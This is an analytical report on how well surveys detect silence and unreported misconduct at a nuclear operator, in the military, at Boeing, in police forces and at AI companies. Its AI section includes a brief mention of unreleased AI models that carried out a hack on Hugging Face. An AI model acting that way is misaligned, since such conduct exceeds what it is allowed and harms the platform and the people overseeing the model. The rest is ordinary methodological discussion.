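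Interviews provide more direct evidence. The consultants read over 400 and concluded that managers' harassment, intimidation and retaliation had discouraged staff from raising concerns. One manager said that after survey results came out, a senior leader called him in and told him to discipline a subordinate for letting staff answer as they had. If employees heard about this, a better score in the next survey could have meant only that they were more careful about their answers.

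TVA accepted that the work environment was chilled and that its management had helped create it. In 2017 it agreed to a long list of corrective actions, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. The NRC still finds similar problems through inspections, most recently at the nuclear company Holtec (NRC, 2026).

### Soldiers and Marines in Iraq

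US Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). The survey, called MHAT IV after the Mental Health Advisory Team that ran it, was mainly about mental health. General George Casey, who commanded the multinational forces, asked for ethics questions while the study was under way, according to a news report on the blog weiwentg (2007).

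Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines surveyed said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, according to Time. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that fewer than half of the troops would report someone for mistreating a civilian.

The question leaves out almost everything a scenario would specify. A respondent could have been thinking of a deliberate murder or of a driver shot by mistake at a checkpoint, and might have answered differently in each case. This makes the 15-point gap between soldiers and Marines hard to interpret. The gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size, and Time links it to strong loyalty among Marines. But the Associated Press reports that the researchers chose the units with the most combat exposure, and the Marines who took part may have had different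 experiences from the soldiers.

About 10% admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property, and more than a third thought torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. As with the police, answers this frank suggest that respondents exaggerated only partly, if at all.

A subcommittee quoted in Time cited the survey as evidence of reluctance to report, and recommended raising the maximum punishment for dereliction of duty in cases of civilian casualties. The reasons it suggested for silence included loyalty, fear for one's career, ignorance and a feeling that the act was justified. Answers to the survey's reporting question can't show which of these reasons was most common, so they don't show whether harsher punishment would help.

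### Boeing

Some Boeing employees approve aspects of the company's aircraft on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They are supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing pays their salaries. In November 2016, while the 737 MAX airliner was being certified, Boeing surveyed these employees about "undue pressure", and more than 520 responded. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, 39% believed that they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of this group had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned workload, schedules and the conflict between their two roles.

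The survey also found that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, according to DeFazio and Larsen, two members of the committee. Yet *From WSJ*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that more than 80% were confident that Boeing had procedures to deal with such concerns. Many respondents evidently believed in the procedures but did not feel safe enough to use them.

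Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that Boeing's internal employee survey was not specifically about this aircraft, and that outsiders learned of it only because an individual gave the results to Congress.

When the House Transportation Committee questioned Boeing's executives in October 2019, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of the airliner division, said that Boeing regularly trained managers on how to treat the FAA's representatives, and that the FAA had audited and accepted the company's actions. So Boeing did respond in some way, but the committee's account has no later survey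 figures to show whether the pressure eased. The problem does not seem to have ended, since the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

The House Transportation Committee (2020) cites a draft survey in which many FAA employees said that senior leaders cared more about helping industry reach its goals. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, called it unacceptable that some employees doubted whether anyone took their safety concerns seriously, and promised a programme to encourage reporting (*FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*).

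After the crashes, Congress also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, more than seven years after the first survey. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also found employees who doubted that the company's reporting systems protected them from retaliation. The panel thought Boeing's reorganization of the unit that works for the FAA had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them.

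### Did the surveys give warning that other sources did not?

Hospitals can use the results of the hospital studies to learn which situations are likely to keep staff quiet, such as when a senior doctor makes a mistake or a patient is watching. Incident reports are a poor source for this, because people who say nothing usually leave no record. But the studies were not designed to give warning about a particular ward. Schwappach and Gehring did not compare the answers with later accidents or observed behaviour, so their study can't show that wards with lower scores were more dangerous.

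When the military ran its survey in Iraq, it already knew of several high-profile cases of alleged abuse. The survey revealed how widespread the reluctance to report was. Individual investigations could not have shown this, because they start with the cases that come to light.

Boeing had more specific warnings than its survey. In June 2016, five months before the survey, some of its engineers questioned whether pilots would struggle with repeated activation of MCAS. The survey, which came almost two years before the first crash, showed that pressure was common among the employees who were supposed to protect the FAA's interests, but it contained no information about the software. The House Transportation Committee later documented several cases in which such employees failed to tell the FAA about potential safety problems. Boeing's managers could have seen this general weakness in the survey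 well before the FAA's letters of investigation, but without results from earlier years or other manufacturers, they couldn't tell whether 39% was unusually high.

TVA did have such comparisons. The 2013 survey put Watts Bar near the bottom of the industry about two years before the complaint that led to the NRC's letter. TVA had also received a warning in 2009, when the NRC issued an order after an employee at another TVA plant was demoted for raising a safety concern. But the survey identified Watts Bar in particular, early enough for TVA to act.

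One plant could be a coincidence, so the figures for all 63 sites are a better test. Allegations are themselves a warning sign. Joe and Blackwood found that they helped predict the next year's human performance problems at US plants, even after controlling for the current year's problems. A survey is therefore worth more if it predicts future allegations better than current allegations do alone. Morrow and colleagues' correlations can be used for a rough check. Let *a* be the correlation between willingness to raise concerns and the same year's allegations (−0.16), *b* its correlation with the next year's (−0.38), and *c* the correlation between the two years' allegations. The correlation between willingness and the next year's allegations, holding the same year's constant, is

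(*b* − *ac*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Whatever the value of *c*, the result is about −0.35 or stronger, so the survey seems to have contained information that the complaints did not. But the estimate is fragile because one site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six, which may have hidden a stronger correlation that year. If *a* were also −0.38 and *c* were 0.6, the result would be only −0.21.

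## Tests of whether the police questionnaire measures what it should, 2010 to 2026

Morrow and colleagues could compare their nuclear survey with the regulator's counts of complaints at each site. Police researchers used the Klockars questionnaire for about two decades before anyone ran a similar systematic test of its criterion validity. Maskály, Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues (2020) compared whole countries in *Assessing the validity of police integrity scale in a comparative context*. The team included two of the questionnaire's designers, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Maria Haberfeld, so the test was not independent.

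### Do national scores agree with other evidence of corruption?

The researchers collected average answers from earlier surveys in many countries and compared them with four outside sources:

- the Corruption Perceptions Index, which scores countries on how corrupt experts and businesspeople believe their public sectors to be
- the International Crime Victimization Survey, which asks members of the public about crimes they have experienced, including officials' demands for bribes
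- the World Values Survey of public attitudes
- the World Governance Indicators, which combine many sources into ratings of matters such as control of corruption.

Maskály and colleagues checked the police answers against outside figures from earlier and later years, with 28 coefficients for each. They describe the agreement as relatively robust, but its strength varied by outside source.

Those 56 coefficients provide much less evidence than 56 separate tests would, because the same countries appear repeatedly and the survey questions are closely related. One unusual country can therefore affect many results at once. There were few countries to compare. Kutnjak Ivković had counted 23 by 2015, and even with all 23, a correlation would have to reach about 0.41 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Some of the national scores are also doubtful, such as the British one from 2004, which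 came from a single police force.

The outside sources also have weaknesses. The Corruption Perceptions Index covers the whole public sector, not just the police, and it records opinions. If officers in a country with a reputation for corruption describe their colleagues in line with it, the survey and the index will agree because both reflect that reputation.

The agreement between national scores and other evidence of corruption still gives the questionnaire some support. If officers everywhere had given the most respectable answer, the two would have had little connection. But exaggeration could produce some of the agreement if officers feel more pressure to condemn misconduct in countries that have less of it.

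### Why this does not validate a ranking of agencies

A police chief or minister usually wants to compare agencies within one country, but a questionnaire that ranks countries correctly can still rank the agencies within every country incorrectly. In the invented example below, each cell gives an agency's average willingness to report on the 1–5 scale, followed by the true share of its officers who take bribes.

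| Country | Northern agency | Central agency | Southern agency | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3; 3% | 4.0; 2% | 3.7; 1% | 4.0; 2% |
| B | 3.3; 13% | 3.0; 12% | 2.7; 11% | 3.0; 12% |
| C | 2.3; 23% | 2.0; 22% | 1.7; 21% | 2.0; 22% |

The correlation between willingness and bribery is −1 for the national averages and −0.92 across all nine agencies. The second figure would look like excellent evidence of validity, even though within each country the agency with the best survey score has the most bribery. A minister who sent investigators to the country's lowest-scoring agency would always choose the one with the least bribery.

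Real agencies could show this pattern if those with the worst scandals ran the most ethics training, and officers learned which answers their instructors wanted. Even accurate agency averages wouldn't show that an officer who answers "definitely not" is more likely to take a bribe than a colleague in the same agency.

Researchers have used the questions to compare agencies without checking the answers against outside evidence. In *Police Integrity, Responsibility, and Discipline*, McDevitt, Posick and colleagues gave three scenarios to officers in seven US agencies and asked whether most of their fellow officers would report the officer in each. Officers rated their peers' willingness to report highest in the two agencies that served fewer than 10,000 people and generally lowest in the three medium-sized ones. The researchers suggest that medium and large agencies may tolerate more deviance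 and so be more susceptible to corruption.

That may be true, but seven agencies is a small sample, and officers in a tiny department might expect a colleague to be reported because everyone there would find out about the misconduct. They might also worry more that someone will recognize their answers. Complaint or disciplinary records could have helped test the researchers' interpretation, but McDevitt and colleagues do not use any.

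### Survey answers and police records in Philadelphia

One team had both survey answers and officers' records. For *Police Integrity and Accountability in Philadelphia* (Greene, Piquero and colleagues, 2004), the Philadelphia police gave researchers the background files, academy results and later records of 1,935 recently recruited officers. Of these, 30.6% had received departmental discipline, 16.6% had been the subject of a physical abuse complaint and 5.4% had been involved in a shooting. The researchers also chose 504 patrol officers at random to survey, and visited roll calls in all 23 police districts to find them. Only five refused. The Fraternal Order of Police, whose objections had stopped Martin's planned survey in Pennsylvania, had members on the project's advisory committee.

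The survey included six of the Klockars scenarios, a 20-statement scale of cynicism and a 15-statement scale of attitudes to ethics. The researchers averaged the answers on the cynicism and ethics scales by district, then compared the records of officers who worked in different districts. They didn't match each officer's answers with that officer's own record.

Officers in the districts with the weakest attitudes to ethics had 1.86 times the odds of involvement in a shooting. If a quarter of officers worked in those districts, roughly 8% of them would have been involved in one, against 4.5% elsewhere. Officers in the most cynical districts had 1.35 times the odds of departmental discipline. Cynicism also had borderline links with shootings and with what the department called "other" misconduct. These are the four reported links out of a possible 14 between the two scales and the seven kinds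 of record, and none involves complaints from the public.

These links are weaker evidence than a sample of 1,935 officers would normally provide, because the officers shared only 23 district scores. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of districts than of individual officers. Shootings are also an odd indicator of integrity, because many are lawful and their number depends on where an officer works. Officers in districts with more male unemployment and child poverty were also more likely to be involved in a shooting, and the estimates for attitudes do not seem to adjust for this.

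However, the district scores were imprecise enough to hide real links, because each was based on an average of about 22 officers. Individual scores on the ethics scale had a standard deviation of 8.17, so chance alone would give district averages a standard deviation of about 8.17/√22 = 1.74. The actual standard deviation was 2.54. The corresponding variances are 3.0 and 6.5, which suggests that nearly half of the variation between districts came from which officers happened to be in the sample.

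The ethics scale also measures something different from willingness to report. One of its statements was that most officers would take action if they knew of misconduct, even by a friend. About 40% of respondents agreed and 23% disagreed. Greene and colleagues dropped this statement from the final score because the answers did not fit with those to the other statements. The wording may explain the poor fit, since this was the only statement on the scale for which agreeing was the ethical answer. But it was also the statement closest to the question about perceived peer willingness. The final score kept a statement about whether officers should protect each other when someone alleges misconduct.

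Answers to the Klockars scenarios varied considerably between districts, which Greene and colleagues took as a sign that one department can contain several cultures. They suggested that these cultures help explain complaints and discipline, but reported no test of the scenario answers against complaint and discipline records. That comparison could have shown whether the questionnaire distinguishes between groups of officers in the same force.

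Background information looked more useful for identifying officers at risk. The researchers counted risk factors such as a past arrest, a suspended driving licence or military discipline. Among officers with four or more, 9.6% had been involved in a shooting, compared with 1.8% of those with none or one. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the same officers' records to choose the factors from over 70 candidates. Even so, it suggests that culture is not the only influence on conduct, whatever the faults of the "bad apples" theory.

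Later analyses of Philadelphia officers mainly compare survey answers with other survey answers. Wolfe and Piquero (2011), in *Organizational Justice and Police Misconduct*, found that officers who thought the department treated its staff fairly were less attached to the code of silence. *Exploring the viability of an attitudes toward ethical behavior scale* reports that officers who considered an act more serious were much more likely to say they would report it. It also suggests that the seriousness rating may be a proxy for general attitudes to ethics. Such studies help explain what the questions have in common, but they can't show whether any of the answers correspond to what officers do.

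Researchers would need to know who gave each answer to link the survey to individual records, and officers who know this have a reason to be less frank. Averaging by district avoids matching names but leaves few groups to compare. Even the Philadelphia method may have affected the answers, since commanders at roll call could see the list of selected officers. Greene and colleagues noticed that many respondents chose "neutral" on the attitude scales and wondered whether it seemed the safe option.

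Disciplinary records are an ambiguous standard because more reporting can lead to more investigations. A researcher who expected good survey scores to go with clean records could mistake a valid questionnaire for a useless one. It would be better to compare survey scores with the number of complaints that officers made, adjusted for how much misconduct there was to report. To make that adjustment, researchers would need an independent estimate of misconduct, based for example on complaints from the public or deliberate tests of officers' honesty.

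### Misconduct that the scenarios leave out

Content validity is easier to examine, because a researcher can compare the scenarios with a list of real cases. In *Crime-based survey instrument for police integrity measurement*, Gottschalk (2010) did this with 57 Norwegian court cases in which officers had been convicted. The crimes were much more varied than the corruption that dominates the original questionnaire, and he proposed a new survey based on them.

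Court cases are a firmer basis for a list of scenarios than researchers' own experience, but they include only misconduct that somebody discovered, prosecutors pursued and a court accepted. The misconduct that colleagues hide best is therefore the least likely to appear, and breaches of internal rules that are not crimes are left out.

None of the 11 original scenarios involves sexual misconduct, which is an important omission. In *Sexual misconduct in police officers*, Sweeting (2021) notes that Britain's police inspectorate recorded 436 cases of officers abusing their position for a sexual purpose between 2014 and 2016. She also cites earlier research in which police officers thought that serious sexual crimes by officers were rare but that sexual harassment of colleagues was common.

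In *Is the blue wall of silence a fallacy in cases of police sexual misconduct?*, Sweeting, Cole and Hills (2022) then asked 382 English officers about eight invented cases of sexual misconduct. The officers were least willing to report sexual harassment between colleagues, the kind of sexual misconduct that police in the earlier research had thought common. They justified their reluctance by playing down its seriousness. Women were more willing to report than men. Few officers would have used a confidential channel, and most preferred to tell their line manager.

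The results otherwise resemble those for bribery and theft. Officers were more willing to report a case if they thought it broke the police code of ethics and deserved heavier discipline. The questions therefore seem to work for sexual misconduct as well. The original scenarios could not have shown how far willingness to report depends on whether the victim is a member of the public or a colleague.

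In 2026, a team led by Livvi Taylor published a broader check of the questionnaire's content, based on 95 studies from around the world. According to Lancaster University's *Mind the gap*, the scenarios in these studies still concentrated on corruption and excessive force. They largely omitted discrimination and sexual violence, and the wrongdoer was rarely a woman. The wrongdoer was a supervisor or other senior officer in only 12.4% of the scenarios. That share had risen very little over two decades of further research, from 9% (one case in 11) in the original questionnaire.

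Few of the questionnaire's scenarios involve senior wrongdoers, which probably makes officers look more willing to report than they are. Swiss cancer staff were less willing to challenge a senior doctor than a junior one over the same mistake, and police officers have at least as much reason to hesitate before accusing a superior. A force could score well on reporting colleagues of equal rank and still have officers who would never report an inspector.

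Only three of the 95 studies explicitly considered peer intervention. This omission makes officers seem less willing to act than they are, because those who would stop a colleague but not report him count as silent. Speaking up on the spot may do more good than a report when an officer makes a minor insult to a suspect, but it would not be enough for a bribe, since the officer could take the next one when nobody was watching.

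A survey could leave out racist abuse, for example, and lose little if the officers who would report a bribe were nearly always the ones who would report the abuse. Researchers can test this by asking about both and checking how closely the answers agree. The available evidence suggests they can't assume close agreement. Swiss hospital staff's answers to different safety cases correlated only weakly, and English officers' willingness to report sexual misconduct varied with the victim.

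*Police whistleblowing* (Taylor, Philpot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 118 papers on officers' willingness to report colleagues and concluded that the field relied too heavily on surveys, a criticism that adding scenarios would not address. The review also found that researchers paid more attention to individual officers' characteristics than to the structures that make reporting difficult, such as the channels available. Only 40 of the 118 papers proposed ways to increase reporting, and most of those recommended training and education.

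A questionnaire about invented cases can show that officers distrust a reporting channel, but not what happens to a report once someone makes it. To learn that, researchers have to study the channel itself and the people who have used it. *Identity fracture* (2025), a study of police whistleblowers' own accounts, observes that few researchers have done so. It found that reporting often damaged officers' sense of who they were in ways they had not anticipated. If officers who reported a colleague did not foresee this harm, respondents to a scenario are unlikely to take it into account.

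### The designers' reply

The questionnaire's defenders can point out that Klockars and colleagues set out to measure an agency's culture, not how much misconduct it has. The questionnaire may still measure culture even if it fails to predict complaints.

This reply is strongest for the questions with the least dramatic answers. When almost a third of the officers in a well-regarded agency don't know that covering up for a drunk colleague breaks the rules, the chief has learned something useful without needing a corruption index to confirm it. The agency's own manual gives the correct answer to the question about policy. An agency could also compare the discipline that officers expect with the penalties in its files, to see whether officers misjudge how it treats misconduct.

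The reply is weaker for willingness to report. A chief cares about this answer mainly because it might indicate what officers would do, and an agency's culture matters largely because it affects conduct. The designers evidently expect some connection between answers and conduct, since two of them helped compare the scores with measures of corruption. Other researchers who treat perceived peer willingness as "susceptibility to corruption" also tend to drop the designers' caution about what the questionnaire measures.

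Criticism of the scenarios has had more effect. Kutnjak Ivković (2009), in *The Croatian police, police integrity, and transition toward democratic policing*, already used a questionnaire about various forms of misconduct. *Exploring Police Integrity* (2019) includes a study of environmental misconduct by police in Estonia and a Ugandan survey with cases of officers who refuse to register complaints or fail to follow up reports of serious crimes. In Britain, Conway and Westmarland (2021), in *The Blue Wall of Silence*, asked about illicit drugs and inappropriate sexual behaviour. Westmarland and Conway (2025), in *Police powers and sexual misconduct*, examine officers' comments on two such scenarios, one about unwanted touching and one about an officer's romance with a burglary victim whose case he had investigated.

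Each new set of scenarios makes surveys harder to compare. If a force replaces the free meals case with one about sexual harassment and its average willingness to report falls, the officers may not have changed. One solution is to keep a few old cases in every survey and present the results for the new ones separately. Researchers would still need to check that the old cases mean the same thing to each group that answers them, a property called measurement invariance. The free meals case evidently meant different things to Thai and Australian officers. A chapter of *Exploring Police Integrity* examines measurement invariance for the Klockars scales.

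## What is known about silence inside AI companies since 2024

Police researchers have three decades of questionnaire results, which they can sometimes compare with complaint files. For AI companies, outsiders rely mainly on public disputes, open letters, a few surveys and the companies' own policies. Much of this evidence concerns employees who disagree with their company's direction or want to talk to people outside it, and little concerns employees who see a colleague break a rule.

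### Secrecy agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

By early 2024, some AI company staff were expressing worries in private. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report on significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies.

Two months later, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree to a non-disparagement term, a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI told former employees it would release them from the promise.

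In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked them not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

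Those four presumably expected trouble if they gave their names, but four people are too few to show how common that fear was. The non-disparagement terms are better evidence, because they applied to many people and came from the company itself. But they only restricted what people could say in public after leaving, so an engineer who found the three missing test scores could still have told her manager. The terms may have affected her indirectly, if she concluded that a company holding her shares would not welcome criticism of any kind.

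The terms have since changed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, asked several companies whether their agreements could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. Its confidentiality clauses could still prevent some public disclosures, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. Google DeepMind also said its clauses limited only public disclosure, and Anthropic said it had no such restrictions.

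In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they may say publicly. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* identifies these limits as non-disclosure agreements. The employees were complaining about contracts, but a company could have a code of silence without them.

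### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, along with an allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

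Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of a hack that unreleased AI models carried out on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to an Associated Press report of October 2026, Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

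*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI fired them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its case in both an internal memo and a public statement. The company called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

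On 8 October, the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise OpenAI. They say that they had kept to the working norms of the time, and argue that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They also say that OpenAI's internal and public communication about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to.

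Such an effect would not depend on which side is right. Even if the three did break a rule, colleagues who had thought the same conduct acceptable might now avoid outside evaluators altogether. But if OpenAI's staff accepted the company's explanation, they might see no reason to worry about raising a concern with a manager.

The evidence for the chilling effect so far is a claim in a letter by three people who had just lost their jobs. They had worked closely with the colleagues in question and may well have heard from them, but they also had a reason to present their dismissal as a danger to others. The letter doesn't show how many employees became more cautious, or about what. An employee might stop answering METR's questions informally but be just as willing as before to report the missing test scores internally. Finding out would have required asking OpenAI's staff about both kinds of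 disclosure before October and again afterwards.

The letter also contains evidence of earlier openness at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues write that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety organizations. People criticizing a former employer have little reason to exaggerate how open it used to be, although a more open past also makes the change they describe look sharper.

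### Open disagreement about the pace of AI

Many AI company employees have spoken publicly about the direction of the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy.

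OpenAI's staff have also argued with their own leaders. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on messages from the company's internal chat system to describe one such dispute.

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful ones. Some wanted to limit future models to internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release would involve said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

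OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

None of this shows that the same employees would report a colleague. Someone who signs a letter about the pace of AI accuses nobody and needs no proof. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so with 393 colleagues, whereas an engineer who reports the researcher with the missing test scores may be the only person who has seen the log. The engineer would also have to keep working with the researcher or the researcher's friends.

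It is unclear whether the signers were opposing their employers, since they addressed the government and company leaders soon expressed similar views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing the frontier in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The signers could not have been sure in July that their leaders would agree, but opposing a company's policy is different from reporting a breach of it. For example, police unions openly fought researchers' plans to survey officers in Pennsylvania and Chicago, but this is not evidence that their members readily reported one another.

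Someone willing to speak up about one problem may not speak up about a similar one. Swiss cancer staff's answers to four cases of unsafe care correlated only weakly with one another. The link between signing a letter and reporting a colleague could easily be weaker. It could even be negative, as at US nuclear plants, where more internal openness went with fewer complaints to the regulator. People may talk to a journalist because they have given up on internal channels, so the number of Axios's sources can't be used to measure openness.

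It is also unclear how many of the sources were employees. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some people who described those debates worked outside the two companies. Her article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists and that some insiders will discuss it with a reporter. She did not set out to estimate what share of staff agree, or how many have a concern they have told nobody about.

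Public events come to light because somebody spoke, so an employee who noticed the missing scores and decided to forget about them would not appear in any of these reports.

### A survey by a whistleblower organization

Surveys can reach people who have kept quiet. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns, developed a survey with Coventry University. The university's ethics board approved the structure and questions. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part.

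The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. AIWI lists four topics: awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for.

AIWI promises not to record IP addresses or use cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It recommends using a personal device and a private network. These precautions address the fear of being identified, which an employer's own survey would have trouble removing because a company can usually monitor its own computers.

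Anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI says that it uses four checks:

- It recruits through routes that give some indication of who people are and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks "trivial" questions about details that only an insider would know.
- It removes sets of answers that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

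These checks should catch a casual impostor but would be less useful against a former employee with a grudge, who could answer the insider questions as well as anyone. They are also in tension with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a security engineer at an AI company would be likely to notice the discrepancy.

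AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will therefore not help or hurt it. This is a sensible way to reduce one form of social desirability bias, but it means the published results won't show whether one company has a bigger problem than another. That kind of comparison, between Agency 2 and Agency 23, was the most useful result of the police questionnaire.

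AIWI says it will publish a report. Readers will have to consider who chose to take part, because people with a concern have more reason to answer a whistleblower organization's survey. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have kept quiet about a safety concern. If 30% of those 100 respond, and 5% of the other 900, the survey will have 30 + 45 = 75 respondents, 40% of whom have kept quiet, although the true figure for the company is 10%. The survey could still show which barriers respondents mention most and which channels they have never heard of, but a percentage for "AI company staff" would need much more caution.

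### The claim that 82% stay silent

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned a fear of losing shares.

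The 82% figure counts respondents who kept quiet about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, although the article's headline mentions only safety. Someone who thought a sales demonstration made the product look better than it was, and didn't say so, would therefore count. So would an employee who said nothing in the meeting but wrote to the team leader that afternoon, even though she had reported her concern internally.

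The answers cover people's whole experience of such meetings rather than a particular year or a typical occasion. Someone who attends 200 meetings a year and has once held back a doubt about a model's accuracy falls in the same group as someone who regularly conceals dangerous test results. The 82% is therefore not comparable with the 35% of US federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in the past year and told nobody.

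"AI worker" is a loose category too. It might include someone who tests the most advanced models for their ability to help make weapons, and someone who adds a chatbot to a bank's website and has no safety framework to enforce. A reader can't apply the percentage to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing how Movchan Agency found its respondents, how it checked their jobs and how many people declined.

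Another reason for caution is that a marketing agency benefits when journalists repeat its numbers, and they are more likely to repeat "82% stay silent" than a vaguer finding. This doesn't show that the agency did anything wrong. University researchers also like striking results, but they usually have to describe their sample and questions in enough detail for critics to find faults. There is more reason to trust AIWI's survey, which has an ethics board and states how it checked respondents.

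The two leading explanations respondents gave, fear of losing shares and fear of being blacklisted, are still worth testing in a better survey. Fear of losing shares has no close equivalent in the police research, and it fits with the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. But people who kept quiet may find it easier to mention blacklisting than to admit they didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues.

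### What companies say about their own policies

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered them, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined. One question lists five types of concern: breaches of the law, breaches of the company's public safety framework, credible safety concerns that may not involve breaking a specific policy, pressure to compromise safety or suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI capabilities. The table shows how many of the five each company said its policy covered, and how it answered the questions about anonymity and about reporting outside the company.

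| Company | Types of concern covered | Anonymous reporting | Protection for disclosure outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 of 5 | Yes, with technical protections and a promise of confidentiality to people who give their names | Full |
| xAI | 1 of 5 | Yes, with no technical protections specified | Only for reports to a competent regulator |
| Anthropic | 5 of 5 | Same as OpenAI | Full |
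| Google DeepMind | 5 of 5 | Yes, with technical protections | Full |

xAI's policy covered only breaches of the law. At the time, it might not have covered the researcher with the missing test scores. The same policy may cover that researcher now, because California has since made it unlawful for large developers to depart from their own safety frameworks.

The question in the last column gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside parties. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who read the answer without the note might think she could safely take a concern to an independent safety organization. The dismissals of October 2026 concerned contact with such an organization. Whatever the three researchers did or didn't share, the one-word answer would have been a poor guide to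 which disclosures OpenAI allowed.

In answer to another question, all four companies said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. This is good news if true, but only an employee who had seen such an investigation could say how it works in practice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the rating exercise that included "speak-up culture", similarly relies on documents. In it, SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

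SaferAI acknowledges that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that it assesses whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. This is reasonable for the assessment's main purpose of finding out what companies have committed to. But "speak-up culture" is a misleading name for the score, because it includes no input from employees.

One advantage of document ratings over surveys is that outsiders can check them. A critic who disagrees with SaferAI can read the same framework. Anthropic's answers to the Future of Life Institute were harder to check, because its whistleblowing policy was not public at the time.

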